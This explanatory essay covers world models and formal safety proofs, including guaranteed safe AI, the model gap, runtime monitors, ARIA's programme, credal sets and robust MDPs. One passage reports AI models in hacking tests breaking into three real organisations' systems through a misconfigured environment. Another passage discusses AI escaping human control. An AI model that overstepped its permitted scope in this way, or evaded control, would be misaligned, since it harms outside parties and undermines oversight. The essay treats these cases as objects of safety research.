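# World models for safety proofs: can a formal model be accurate and cautious enough for the proof to hold in reality?

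## What is a world model, and what part does it play in a safety proof?

A world model is a mathematical description of how a system's surroundings respond to its actions. The system may be a robot, an autopilot, a piece of software or an AI. Engineers need a world model to prove such a system safe because a proof concerns mathematical objects, and a warehouse or a power grid is not one. They describe the surroundings in equations or rules, then write a safety specification, which states precisely, in the model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable. The last step is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification in every case the model allows, whereas testing checks only some of those cases.

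Chip designers and programmers have worked this way for decades. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose doing the same for advanced AI. Their scheme combines a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier, which produces the proof or some other checkable bound. The AI can stay a black box because the verifier checks its behaviour against the world model. Without a world model, they point out, a verifier can establish only how inputs relate to outputs, such as which command follows a given sensor reading, while most people care about what happens after the command. They also suggest that the world may be easier to describe than the AI. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They concede that whether the same holds in other domains is an empirical question.

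### A cart and a wall

Suppose a robot cart rolls along a straight track towards a wall. Its state is a pair of numbers, the distance $d$ to the wall in metres and the speed $v$ in metres per second. Once a second a controller picks one of two actions: *cruise*, which holds the speed, or *brake*, which slows the cart at a rate $b$ until the next decision or until it stands still. A transition rule gives the state one second later:

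- cruise: $d$ becomes $d - v$, and $v$ stays the same;
- brake, when $v \ge b$: $d$ becomes $d - v + b/2$, and $v$ becomes $v - b$;
- brake, when $v < b$: the cart stops after $v^2/2b$ metres, so $d$ becomes $d - v^2/2b$, and $v$ becomes 0.

That is the whole world model. The safety specification is that $d \ge 0$ at all times. The controller cruises only if $d - v \ge v^2/2b$, that is, if the cart would still have room to stop after one more second at its current speed. Otherwise it brakes.

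The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. Here the invariant is that the distance left is at least the stopping distance, or $d \ge v^2/2b$. Suppose it holds now. If the cart cruises, the controller's rule ensures that it holds a second later. If the cart brakes from a speed of $b$ or more, the new stopping distance is $(v-b)^2/2b$, which equals $v^2/2b - v + b/2$. Both sides of the inequality have fallen by $v - b/2$, so it still holds. If the cart brakes to a standstill, it uses up $v^2/2b$ metres, which is at most $d$, so the invariant holds then too. Since $v^2/2b$ is never negative, neither is $d$. The argument covers all of the infinitely many starting distances and speeds that satisfy the invariant.

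If $b = 2$, a cart moving at 4 m/s needs 4 metres to stop. At 8 metres from the wall it may cruise for one more second, then brake at 4 metres and stop just at the wall. But if the floor is wet and the cart can decelerate at only 1, it reaches the wall at about 2.8 m/s. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the proof represents the floor only through $b$, and somebody had to choose that number. The difference between the world model and the conditions in which the system really runs is called the model gap, and the later sections are mostly about its size.

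Researchers have proved safety for much more realistic versions of the cart. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) treats a robot among moving obstacles. A robot with speed $v$ and braking rate $b$ needs $v^2/2b$ metres and $v/b$ seconds to stop. In that time an obstacle with top speed $V$ can come closer by at most $Vv/b$, so the robot has to stay farther away than the sum of the two distances. The model only bounds the obstacle's speed and doesn't need to predict its path. The paper proves "passive safety", which means that the robot touches nothing while it is driving, though something may still run into it once it has stopped. The proof covers circular, spinning and spiral paths and was done with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix the discrete decisions of software with continuous motion. It leaves $b$ and $V$ as symbols without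 numerical values. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) explains how to write such models.

### Three ways to be unsure about the floor

An engineer who doesn't know $b$ exactly can model that uncertainty in more than one way, and the choice changes what can be proved.

The familiar way to represent uncertainty in a model is with probabilities. If records show that the floor is wet on one run in a hundred, the model can give the cart a deceleration of 2 with probability 0.99 and of 1 with probability 0.01. With the controller above, we can then no longer prove that the cart never hits the wall, only that it does so on at most one run in a hundred, provided the records are a fair guide to the future.

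In computer science, nondeterminism means listing several possible behaviours without giving them probabilities, so the proof must cover them all. It does not mean randomness, as it often does in everyday speech. For example, the model might allow any deceleration between 1 and 2 m/s². The controller must then plan for 1, and at 4 m/s it needs 8 metres to stop instead of 4, but a guarantee of "never" is possible again. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach particularly for modelling people. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, so the world model may instead specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must check the specification against every one.

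Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty for which there are no good grounds to assign a single probability. Suppose the cart moves to a new warehouse, where the manager reports that the floor is wet "now and then". An engineer might put the chance somewhere between 0.1% and 5%, with no reason to prefer any figure in that range. The model can include the whole range, and the verifier then reports the worst case, up to one run in twenty. The evidence would not justify a single figure of 2.5%, even though it would look more informative. A range of distributions like this one is a simple example of a credal set, which a later section defines.

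One formal definition has room for all of this. In the appendix to their paper, Dalrymple and colleagues define a world model as a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)).$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions and $O$ the set of observations, such as sensor readings; $\Delta$ stands for probability distributions and $\mathcal{P}$ for sets. For each state and action, the model returns a *set of probability distributions* over what the system will observe and what state the world will be in. If the set has one member, the model is an ordinary probabilistic one. If each member gives a single outcome probability 1, the set is a plain list of possibilities. Sets between these two extremes can express the manager's "now and then".

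### Over-approximation and sound abstraction

The model with every deceleration between 1 and 2 allows everything the real cart can do, as long as the real tyres stay within that range. It also allows some things the cart probably never does, such as switching from perfect grip to poor grip and back every second. Such a model is called an over-approximation. If no run in the model ends badly, no real run does, because every real run is among the model's runs.

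A proof in an over-approximate model carries over to reality if it is about all runs ("the cart never hits the wall"), but not if it shows only that something can happen ("the cart can reach the loading bay within a minute"), because the run that reaches the bay may exist only in the model. Over-approximation is also easy to achieve, but a model that allows too much is useless. For example, a model that allows any deceleration down to zero covers every floor, but the only controller anyone can prove safe in it is one that never moves the cart.

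Dalrymple and colleagues give the precise version under the name of sound abstraction. Take a detailed state space $X$ with dynamics $f : X \to \Delta X$, which sends each state to a distribution over next states. Take a coarser state space $A$ (the letter no longer stands for actions) with its own dynamics $g : A \to \Delta A$, and an abstraction relation $a : X \to \mathcal{P}A$ that assigns to each detailed state the coarse states that describe it. The abstraction is sound if

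$$f \circ a \preceq a \circ g,$$

where the compositions run from left to right. On the left, the detailed world takes one step and someone then describes the result in coarse terms. On the right, someone describes the present state first and then lets the coarse model take the step. The condition is that the right-hand side covers whatever can come out on the left.

For the cart, let $X$ contain everything about the tyres, floor and motor, and let the description keep only $d$ and $v$. Let the coarse dynamics return a set of next states, as the general definition of a world model permits, with one state for each way the deceleration can vary between 1 and 2. During braking, the real next distance and speed must always lie in that set. If this holds for one step from every state, it holds for any number of steps, so if the coarse model is safe, the detailed one is too.

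To *prove* that an abstraction is sound, one needs the detailed dynamics $f$ in mathematical form, which makes $f$ a model too. The definition therefore relates a rough model to a finer one, and it brings the proof closer to reality only as far as the finer model can be trusted.

### What the definition of a guaranteed safe system demands

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that a verifier has produced from a world model and a specification. The verifier may also use a set or distribution of world models or specifications. The guarantee may be a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation. One of their criteria is that the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification,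 and should over-approximate them conservatively where feasible.

The model has to cover only what is "relevant", and the paper says explicitly that it need not be complete. It can leave out the colour of the wall, for example. It must describe the world in enough detail to state the specification, and it must predict what would follow from a given output of the AI. The researchers also want it to represent the conditions under which it applies. Because its assumptions may hold only part of the time, they want people or programs to be able to audit it, or monitor it while the system runs.

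Even so, "all relevant effects" is a demanding condition. For the cart, these effects include worn brake pads, a shifting load, a person stepping onto the track, and changes to the floor from a year of the cart's own traffic. Deciding that an effect is irrelevant requires knowledge of the world, which the verifier cannot supply because it works only from the list of effects it is given.

### Six levels of world model

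The value of a safety proof varies greatly with the world model it is about. Dalrymple and colleagues arrange the possible approaches to world models on a scale. The cart examples are not theirs.

| Level | World model | Example for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the implementation | A controller that learned to brake by trial and error on a dry floor |
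| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network, trained on recordings of past runs, that predicts the cart's next position |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which its builders can test by checking that it gives enough credence to models made by humans | A program that proposes many theories of tyre grip and gives the textbook friction law a fair weight |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have audited in full | A readable model in which moisture affects grip, with every line checked by a tyre engineer |
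| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | A derivation, from the physics of rubber and concrete, of the range from 1 to 2 |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | "The controller never sends *cruise* and *brake* together" |

The scale ranks approaches by how much safety they would give *if they succeeded*, not by how likely they are to succeed, and the two orders may well be opposite. The researchers expect Level 4 to need an immense amount of computation, and hope to reduce it by stacking approximate models, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and a molecule as atoms. They also note that a perfect model of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law alone.

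Level 5 is the highest level, but it covers only claims about the system's own outputs, as in the table, because the claims must hold in all possible worlds. It does not cover a claim like "the cart does not hit the wall". Even a claim about outputs assumes that the computer works as designed, and attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the underlying hardware.

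Most of the models that people trust today were written by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues mention models for aircraft controllers, self-driving cars, epidemics and particle physics. They place this manual approach at Level 4 or 5, which seems too high. For example, nobody has derived an epidemic simulator from the laws of physics, so by the wording of the scale it belongs at Level 3 if experts have audited it thoroughly. One system can combine several levels, with a strict model of its own machinery and a looser one of the people around it.

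### Who is building such models

The largest effort to build this machinery is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the paper above, and runs to the end of 2027. ARIA originally planned to combine scientific world models and proofs into a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. One strand would create a language and platform for world models and specifications, a second would use machine learning to help domain experts build the models, and a third would try the result in real applications. ARIA offered a single grant of £18 million for the machine-learning strand, with applications due on 1 October 2025.

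ARIA never awarded the grant. In a November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that the leading AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. The £18 million went into the modelling tools instead. Nora Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives a second reason for the change, which is that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The tools now have to serve fleets of AI agents that write models and proofs, while humans steer and audit them. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the teams working on the underlying theory. Their task is to develop a common mathematical language that can model, and soundly over-approximate, a wide range of domains.

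The first application is cybersecurity, where ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports eight funded projects. According to its funding page, teams must back the key security properties of their software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated threat models and assumptions, and a separate team then attacks each verified system. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, but the world model there can be small. For translating code safely, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a world model that consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can and cannot do. Power grids and supply chains need a far larger model, and ARIA cancelled the second funding call it had planned for such physical applications. The projects from the first call continue to their scheduled end.

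## When does a proof about a model hold in the real world?

A safety proof about a world model carries over to the real machine only if the machine does nothing that the model rules out. Let $M$ be the set of runs that the model allows, $S$ the set of safe runs, and $R$ the set of runs that the real machine can produce. Formal verification shows that $M \subseteq S$. To conclude that $R \subseteq S$, one also needs $R \subseteq M$, which means that the model over-approximates the machine's behavior. More work on the proof cannot establish this. If $R \subseteq M$ fails, the machine may or may not be safe. A cart on a wet floor may still stop in time because it happens to be moving slowly, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

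As with sound abstraction, a proof of $R \subseteq M$ would need an exact mathematical description of the real machine, and *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) notes that physics never quite provides one. Engineers instead support the claim by testing whether the machine ever does anything the model rules out, checking each step while the machine runs, or estimating the probability that the model is wrong and including it in the guarantee.

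### Wide models and conformance tests

Even a generous over-approximation may miss some real behaviour, and conformance testing is the search for such behaviour. A conformance test checks whether the cart lost between 1 and 2 m/s in every full second of braking, while an ordinary safety test checks only whether it hit the wall. If the cart loses only 0.9 m/s in any full second, the model is wrong, even if the cart stopped ten metres from the wall. Conformance tests are much more informative because every stop yields data, whereas near-collisions are rare.

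Tests that find no deviations from the model put a statistical upper limit on the deviation rate. If each second of braking has a chance $p$ of falling outside the model, and the seconds are independent, then the probability of $n$ seconds in a row without a deviation is $(1-p)^n$. This drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds roughly $3/n$. So 30,000 seconds without a deviation, a bit more than eight hours of braking, support a deviation rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about five weeks of braking without a deviation.

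The weak point is the assumption that the observations are independent. Thirty thousand seconds of braking on one dry day are closer to a single observation of the floor's condition. The machine itself can also change the conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles without trouble, after which human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

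We can prove things about the controller instead of only testing it, because software, unlike the controller's surroundings, is already a mathematical object. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) is a case study of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars. It starts from a broad, verified description of safe control choices, then proves that particular controllers choose only among these, so the safety proof applies to them too. To connect the model with what happens on the road, the study uses ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer.

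### Checking each step as it happens

ModelPlex checks whether the run in progress fits the model, instead of showing that every real run does. It uses a runtime monitor, a program that compares what happens with what the model allows. While every observed step fits, the run so far is one of the model's runs and the proof covers it. When a step doesn't fit, the monitor triggers a fallback.

Mitsch and Platzer explain this with a water tank. The tank holds at most $m$ litres and now contains $x$. A controller sets the flow $f$ in litres per second, positive for filling and negative for draining, and it makes a new decision at least every $T$ seconds. The safety specification is $0 \le x \le m$. With a plus sign for values at the next reading, and $t^+$ for the time since the last decision, the monitor condition is

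$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{T}, \qquad x^+ = x + f^+ t^+, \qquad x \ge 0,\quad x^+ \ge 0,\quad 0 \le t^+ \le T.$$

The inequality on the left limits what the controller may choose. The equation in the middle describes the physics: the level should change by flow multiplied by time. The conditions on the right keep the level from dropping below empty and the controller from deciding too late.

Suppose the tank can hold 100 litres and contains 96, and $T$ is 10 seconds. The condition permits an inflow of at most $(100-96)/10 = 0.4$ litres per second. The controller picks 0.3, so ten seconds later the level should be 99 litres. If the sensor reads 99, the step passes. If it reads 99.5, the equation fails and the monitor raises an alarm, although nothing has overflowed. A valve may be letting in more than it should, but whatever the cause, the real tank has done something the model rules out.

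A step that passes can't overflow the tank, because the level rises by at most $(m-x)/T$ per second for at most $T$ seconds. The general theorem works by induction. If the system starts in a permitted state and each pair of consecutive readings passes the monitor, then the whole sequence is a run of the model, and the earlier proof showed that all such runs are safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* describes the proof as incomplete until the machine runs and the measurements complete it.

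An alarm that monitors the specification itself, sounding when $x > m$, would come too late because the water would already have overflowed, though it would be simpler. A monitor condition written by hand can easily be wrong, for instance if it checks $x \ge 0$ only at the end of a step. ModelPlex therefore uses a theorem prover to derive the condition. It starts from the statement "some run of the model leads from the old reading to the new one" and reduces it to arithmetic that a small computer can evaluate while the machine is running.

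One difficulty is that real sensors are noisy, so an exact equation like the one above would raise alarms constantly. The remedy is to include the expected noise and disturbance in the model before proving anything, so that only deviations beyond what the model allows raise an alarm.

The other difficulty, that the monitor notices a deviation only after it has happened, is harder to remove. Before each action, ModelPlex also checks whether the tank would stay within its limits even if the true flow differed from the chosen one by some bounded amount. If the bound is 0.05 litres per second, choosing a flow of 0.3 could bring the level to at most 99.5, which is safe. But if a burst pipe adds a litre per second, the tank overflows in about three seconds, well before the next reading. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible without some limit on how far reality can depart from the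 model. ModelPlex therefore still relies on an assumption about the world, that the model is never wrong by more than a stated amount within one cycle, but this is much weaker and easier to test than the assumption that the model is right.

The fallback has a similar problem, because it was proved safe in the same model that the alarm has just shown to be wrong. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines whose sensors reveal only part of their state. It finds that the monitor catches physical deviations at the earliest possible moment. It also finds that the system could have recovered if the fallback had stepped in when the deviation began, but this result, too, is about recovery in the model.

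Even so, this is probably the most practical way to connect a model to the world, and it suits AI particularly well. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes wrapping such monitors around controllers that learn by trial and error. The learned controller can propose any action, but the monitor blocks those that the verified model does not permit.

### Putting a number on the chance that the model is wrong

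If the model may be wrong, one can say how likely that is and weaken the guarantee to match. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose a proof covers $n$ steps, and at each step the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Then the specification holds in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the result is about 0.37. The cart decides once a second, so it completes 10,000 steps in under three hours. Over that time, even a correct proof guarantees only about a 37% chance of safety. If $\varepsilon = 0.000001$, the guarantee for 10,000 steps rises to about 99%, but if the cart runs day and night, it falls to about 37% after a million steps, or about twelve days.

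The bound is pessimistic in that it counts every error in the model as an accident, but it can also be too optimistic. The multiplication is valid only if $\varepsilon$ limits the chance of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. If $\varepsilon$ limits only the chance at each step taken alone, the guaranteed figure is $1 - n\varepsilon$, because errors at different steps might occur in different runs. That figure is zero for the first set of numbers and still 99% for the second.

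A more basic worry is that $\varepsilon$ comes from conformance tests or someone's judgement, not from a proof. Five weeks of perfect braking data are barely enough to support an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), treat a different kind of error, a flaw in the argument as a whole. Their main example was the assurance that a new particle collider would not destroy the Earth. Let $X$ be the accident and $A$ the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

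$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose an argument proves that the risk is one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in 1,000 if it is flawed. The case where the argument is sound contributes about $10^{-9}$ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes $10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6}$. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the proved figure. Lowering the proved figure to one in a trillion would still leave the total at about one in a million.

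A machine-checked proof reduces $P(\text{not } A)$, since slips of reasoning become very rare. But an argument is also flawed if its proof is sound but about the wrong model, and a proof checker can't detect that. The least certain number is $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, the risk if the argument is worthless, which one has to estimate without using the argument.

In a 2012 paper on two-channel systems, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed how to use such doubts to calculate the risk of an accident. They consider software so simple and so thoroughly verified that it is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail in operation. Meeting a specification isn't enough to make a program perfect, because the specification may be mistaken. An assessor gives a probability $q$ that the software is *not* perfect. The software runs alongside a more complicated channel that fails on a fraction $p$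 of demands, and an accident requires both to fail. Whether the simple channel is perfect doesn't depend on which demand comes up, so the chance that the complicated channel fails on a given demand *and* the simple one is imperfect is $p \times q$. The chance of an accident can't be higher than that. Multiplying the two channels' failure rates wouldn't be valid, because the situations that make one program fail tend to make another fail too. If $p$ is one in 10,000 and $q$ is one in 1,000, the chance of an accident on a given demand is at most one in ten million.

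This is a good argument for small monitors and simple fallbacks, but it doesn't remove the need to estimate $q$, which must include the chance that both channels rely on the same incorrect model of the world.

### What has happened to verified systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, a group of servers keeps copies of the same data, and machine-checked proofs show that clients see consistent answers. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which made servers crash or return wrong results.

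Of the 16 bugs, eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, two were in the specifications, and none were in the verified protocols. The connecting code is a few hundred lines long and embodies the proof's assumptions about its surroundings, which are in effect its world model. Verdi's server, for example, was written as if one read from the network would always deliver a complete client request, and it crashed when a read delivered only part of one. Chapar's proof assumed a network that neither loses nor repeats messages, but its code used a protocol that can do both. A repeated message could overwrite a newer value with an older one, so a client might see a reply but not the request that caused it.

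Three research prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues warn that by focusing on source code they may have missed bugs elsewhere, such as in the operating system. Still, the absence of protocol bugs is impressive, because mature unverified systems have many. After learning where the bugs were, the team built a conformance testing toolkit that mostly tests the interfaces between what was proved and everything else. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

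A more encouraging case is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a program that the American military research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams rebuilt the software of a quadcopter and an unmanned Boeing helicopter around formally verified components, including an operating-system kernel called seL4. Professional hackers, who had easily taken over the original quadcopter, then attacked the new versions. Even starting with control of a non-critical part of the onboard computer, they could not reach the flight controls. The verified components withstood skilled attackers, which is stronger evidence than operating without incident would be. But the proofs dealt with mostly digital surroundings and didn't cover physical conditions such as gusts of wind.

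### Do proofs reach the physical world at all?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI think the whole problem is modelling the physical world. They argue that proofs work on symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. They cite the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool, PropCheck, to rule out certain faults in its onboard software. The verification covered the program's logic, but not the descent through the atmosphere or a bad transistor in the computer running the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk. The critics expect proofs about AI to be similarly limited, with guarantees about rough approximations over short periods but none against the most important threats.

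In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software testing tool, argues that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather put that effort into asking directly what could go wrong.

The objection is right about what a proof establishes, and the conditional statement at the start of this section already allows for it. But moving a problem can be progress if the new question is easier to answer. "Does this floor always allow a deceleration of at least 1?" is much easier than "Will this controller ever hit a wall?", and a tyre engineer can answer it without knowing anything about the controller. The move is clearly worthwhile for a cart. It is less clear whether it is worthwhile for a virus or an election, which the chapters on DNA screening and human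 behaviour discuss. The dispute over whether everything could in principle be derived from physics also bears on this question, but it belongs with the discussion of joining models.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipated the objection and gave two further replies. The first is that every method of making AI safe relies on some beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. This is true even of testing, since a million miles of safe driving are evidence about future miles only if the future resembles the past. The second is that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any means. That doesn't quite follow. Doctors trust some drugs because of trials, with only a vague idea of how the drugs work. A trial samples the real world, including causes nobody has listed, which a proof would leave out. A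 trial relies on different and sometimes weaker assumptions, but its result is also weaker, because it can estimate a failure rate but can't show that failure will never happen.

Their other reply concerns AI that might escape human control. The most worrying scenarios involve a system that can reliably make and carry out complicated plans. The argument is that if such a system is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This counters the claim that the world is too chaotic to predict, since such chaos would also defeat the AI's plans. It supports safety proofs less well. A planner can pick the routes it finds predictable, watch what happens and correct its course, but a proof must cover every route in advance. The planner's knowledge may also consist of billions of numbers in a neural network that no human can audit. And an AI can do serious damage by accident,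 without reliable planning.

### Narrowing the gap without closing it

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a software engineering paper, gives the fullest recent statement of the problem. In addition to the model gap, it describes a requirement gap between what people want and what they wrote down. A sound proof can settle whether a program is correct for a fixed model and fixed requirements, but it cannot show that the model matches reality or that the requirements match what people want.

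They argue that nobody can certify the model gap closed in an open, changing world. To do so, someone would have to show that the model leaves out nothing that matters. That is a claim about what lies outside the model, so reasoning within the model can't establish it. Adding a missing detail produces a bigger model, and the same question arises about that one. Testing in the real world can't settle the question either, because many of the conditions that matter, such as large power cuts or break-ins, are too rare, expensive or dangerous to try out, and others don't exist yet. Even a model that is adequate today may not stay so, because suppliers, hardware and attackers change, and people change their behaviour in response to the system itself.

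A case from AI testing shows how ordinary the missing fact can be. Krentsel and colleagues cite a review of 141,006 test runs of Anthropic's models on hacking exercises. The instructions said that there was no internet access. In three runs a misconfigured test environment did provide it, and the models got into the real systems of three organisations, apparently treating them as part of the exercise. (How optimisers find and exploit such gaps is the subject of a later section.)

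The argument seems sound, but it rules out only a certificate of completeness. It doesn't show that the gap is large in any particular case, or that decent evidence can't bound the risk from it. Krentsel and colleagues accept this and concentrate on narrowing the gap. They want developers to write down each important assumption and turn it into a monitor that checks it while the system runs. New systems should go to a few users first, with a tested way to roll back. If the model and reality don't match, developers should revise the model as well as repair the program. Krentsel and colleagues sensibly warn that monitors built from the same documents as the model may share its omissions, so operators also need independent measurements. Events that nobody listed remain a problem, and a later section deals with them.

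They allow an exception for settings with explicit bounds. Their example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, the required output is $(x+y) \bmod 256$, and the model can contain every case. Both gaps close, but only for that property and only if the circuit follows the fixed rules of Boolean logic. Speed, power use, heat and faults would each need a larger model with a gap of its own. Checking a mathematical proof is similar, because the formal rules are themselves what the model has to describe.

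Even a physical adder falls outside the exception, and so does the cart. But engineers can bring a physical setting somewhat closer to it by changing the world to suit the model. They can fence off the track, roughen the floor, and halt the cart whenever a moisture sensor reads too high. The model then no longer needs to describe pedestrians or puddles, but it must describe the fence and the sensor correctly.

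## How can a model express what its builders do not know?

One engineer may know that a floor is wet on exactly half of all days, while another has no idea how often it is wet. If each must put a single probability into the model, both will probably write 50%, and the model will not record the difference in what they know.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg made this difference famous in 1961 with a thought experiment about urns. Kosoy (2024) gives this version in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. Urn I holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn II holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a chosen urn is a chosen colour. People usually value bets on red and black equally within each urn, but they value both bets on urn II less than either bet on urn I.

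No single probability can produce those prices. If red has probability $q$ in urn II, the two bets on that urn are worth $100q$ and $100(1-q)$ dollars, which add up to 100 dollars whatever $q$ is. The two bets on urn I also add up to 100 dollars, so the bets on urn II can't both be cheaper than those on urn I.

The pattern isn't universal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions experiments in which it was rarer than expected, and a rival explanation that people who are offered a bet suspect the person offering it knows something they don't. Whatever the psychology, a modeller has reason to care about the distinction, because over a thousand draws with replacement, urn I will give close to 500 reds, while urn II may give none.

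### Sets of probabilities

The usual remedy is to replace the single distribution with a set of them. A credal set, a term due to the philosopher Isaac Levi, is a closed convex set of probability distributions, and the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory around such sets. For a credal set $K$ and a payoff $f$, the lower and upper expectations are

$$\underline{E}[f] = \min_{P \in K} E_P[f], \qquad \overline{E}[f] = \max_{P \in K} E_P[f].$$

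A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, and closed if it contains its own boundary. Kosoy points out that requiring both involves no loss of generality, because adding the missing mixtures and boundary points does not change any worst-case expectation.

Suppose someone puts the chance of red in urn II between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet on either color from that urn then has a lowest expected value of $40, while a bet on either color from urn I is worth $50. These are Ellsberg's prices, and red and black still have the same price within each urn.

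The worst-case rule is to choose the action with the highest lower expectation of payoff or, if the numbers are losses, the lowest upper expectation. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about preferences. Most of the axioms are standard, for example that preferences are complete and transitive, but two are distinctive. The first is that mixing each of two options with the same sure payoff, in the same proportion, never changes which is better. The second is that if two options are equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them is at least as good as either. A Bayesian would consider the coin toss exactly as good. But if you toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from urn II, you win with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so the coin removes the ambiguity. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if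 by the worst case over some credal set.

Now suppose the warehouse cart can take a short cut through a loading bay. Its engineers put the probability of failure between 0.1 and 0.3, with a best guess of 0.12. A failure costs 10. The long way round always costs 1.5. At the best guess the short cut costs 1.2 on average, so it looks better. Its upper expectation is 3, so the worst-case rule chooses the long way. The break-even probability is 0.15. If the true figure is 0.3, following the best guess wastes 1.5 per trip, while if it is 0.1, following the worst case wastes only 0.5. (A later section deals with what such caution costs in practice.)

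### Worst cases in sequence

A cart makes a series of decisions, and each affects the situation it faces next. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, a probabilistic world model that attaches a reward to each step. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition rule with a set of possible rules, and an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, picks the worst one.

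If nature can choose separately for every state $s$ and action $a$, from a set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, then the best guaranteed value of each state satisfies

$$v(s) = \max_{a} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\bigr],$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts the future. For each action, nature picks the worst distribution, and the controller then picks the action whose worst case is best. A computer can start from any values and apply the equation repeatedly until they settle.

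Sets that permit these separate choices are called rectangular, because a rectangle contains every combination of values from two ranges. But many real unknowns are shared between states, so the choices are not separate. Suppose a cart crosses two stretches of floor on each trip. The first is slippery only on damp days, and the second, which is dusty, is slippery only on dry days. The share of damp days is unknown but lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Whatever the share, the cart meets exactly one slippery stretch per trip. A rectangular model allows a share of 0.7 for the first stretch and 0.3 for the second, which gives an impossible worst case of 1.4 slippery stretches per trip on average.

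*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which one unknown number governs two states, and no value of that number is bad in both. A policy can then guarantee an average payoff of 0.25. If each state had its own unknown number, the policy could guarantee nothing.

People use rectangular sets anyway because the alternative is hard to compute. Grand-Clément shows that for general sets, even finding the worst case of a *fixed* policy is NP-hard, which means that with every known method, the computing time can become unmanageable as the problem grows. The proof links this problem to that of finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), approximating the answer is also NP-hard.

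One compromise is to require nature to choose jointly for all the actions in one state, but separately for different states. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) explains that this gives less pessimistic values but harder problems, and that the best policy may need to randomise. Another compromise is to make all the transitions depend on a small number of shared factors.

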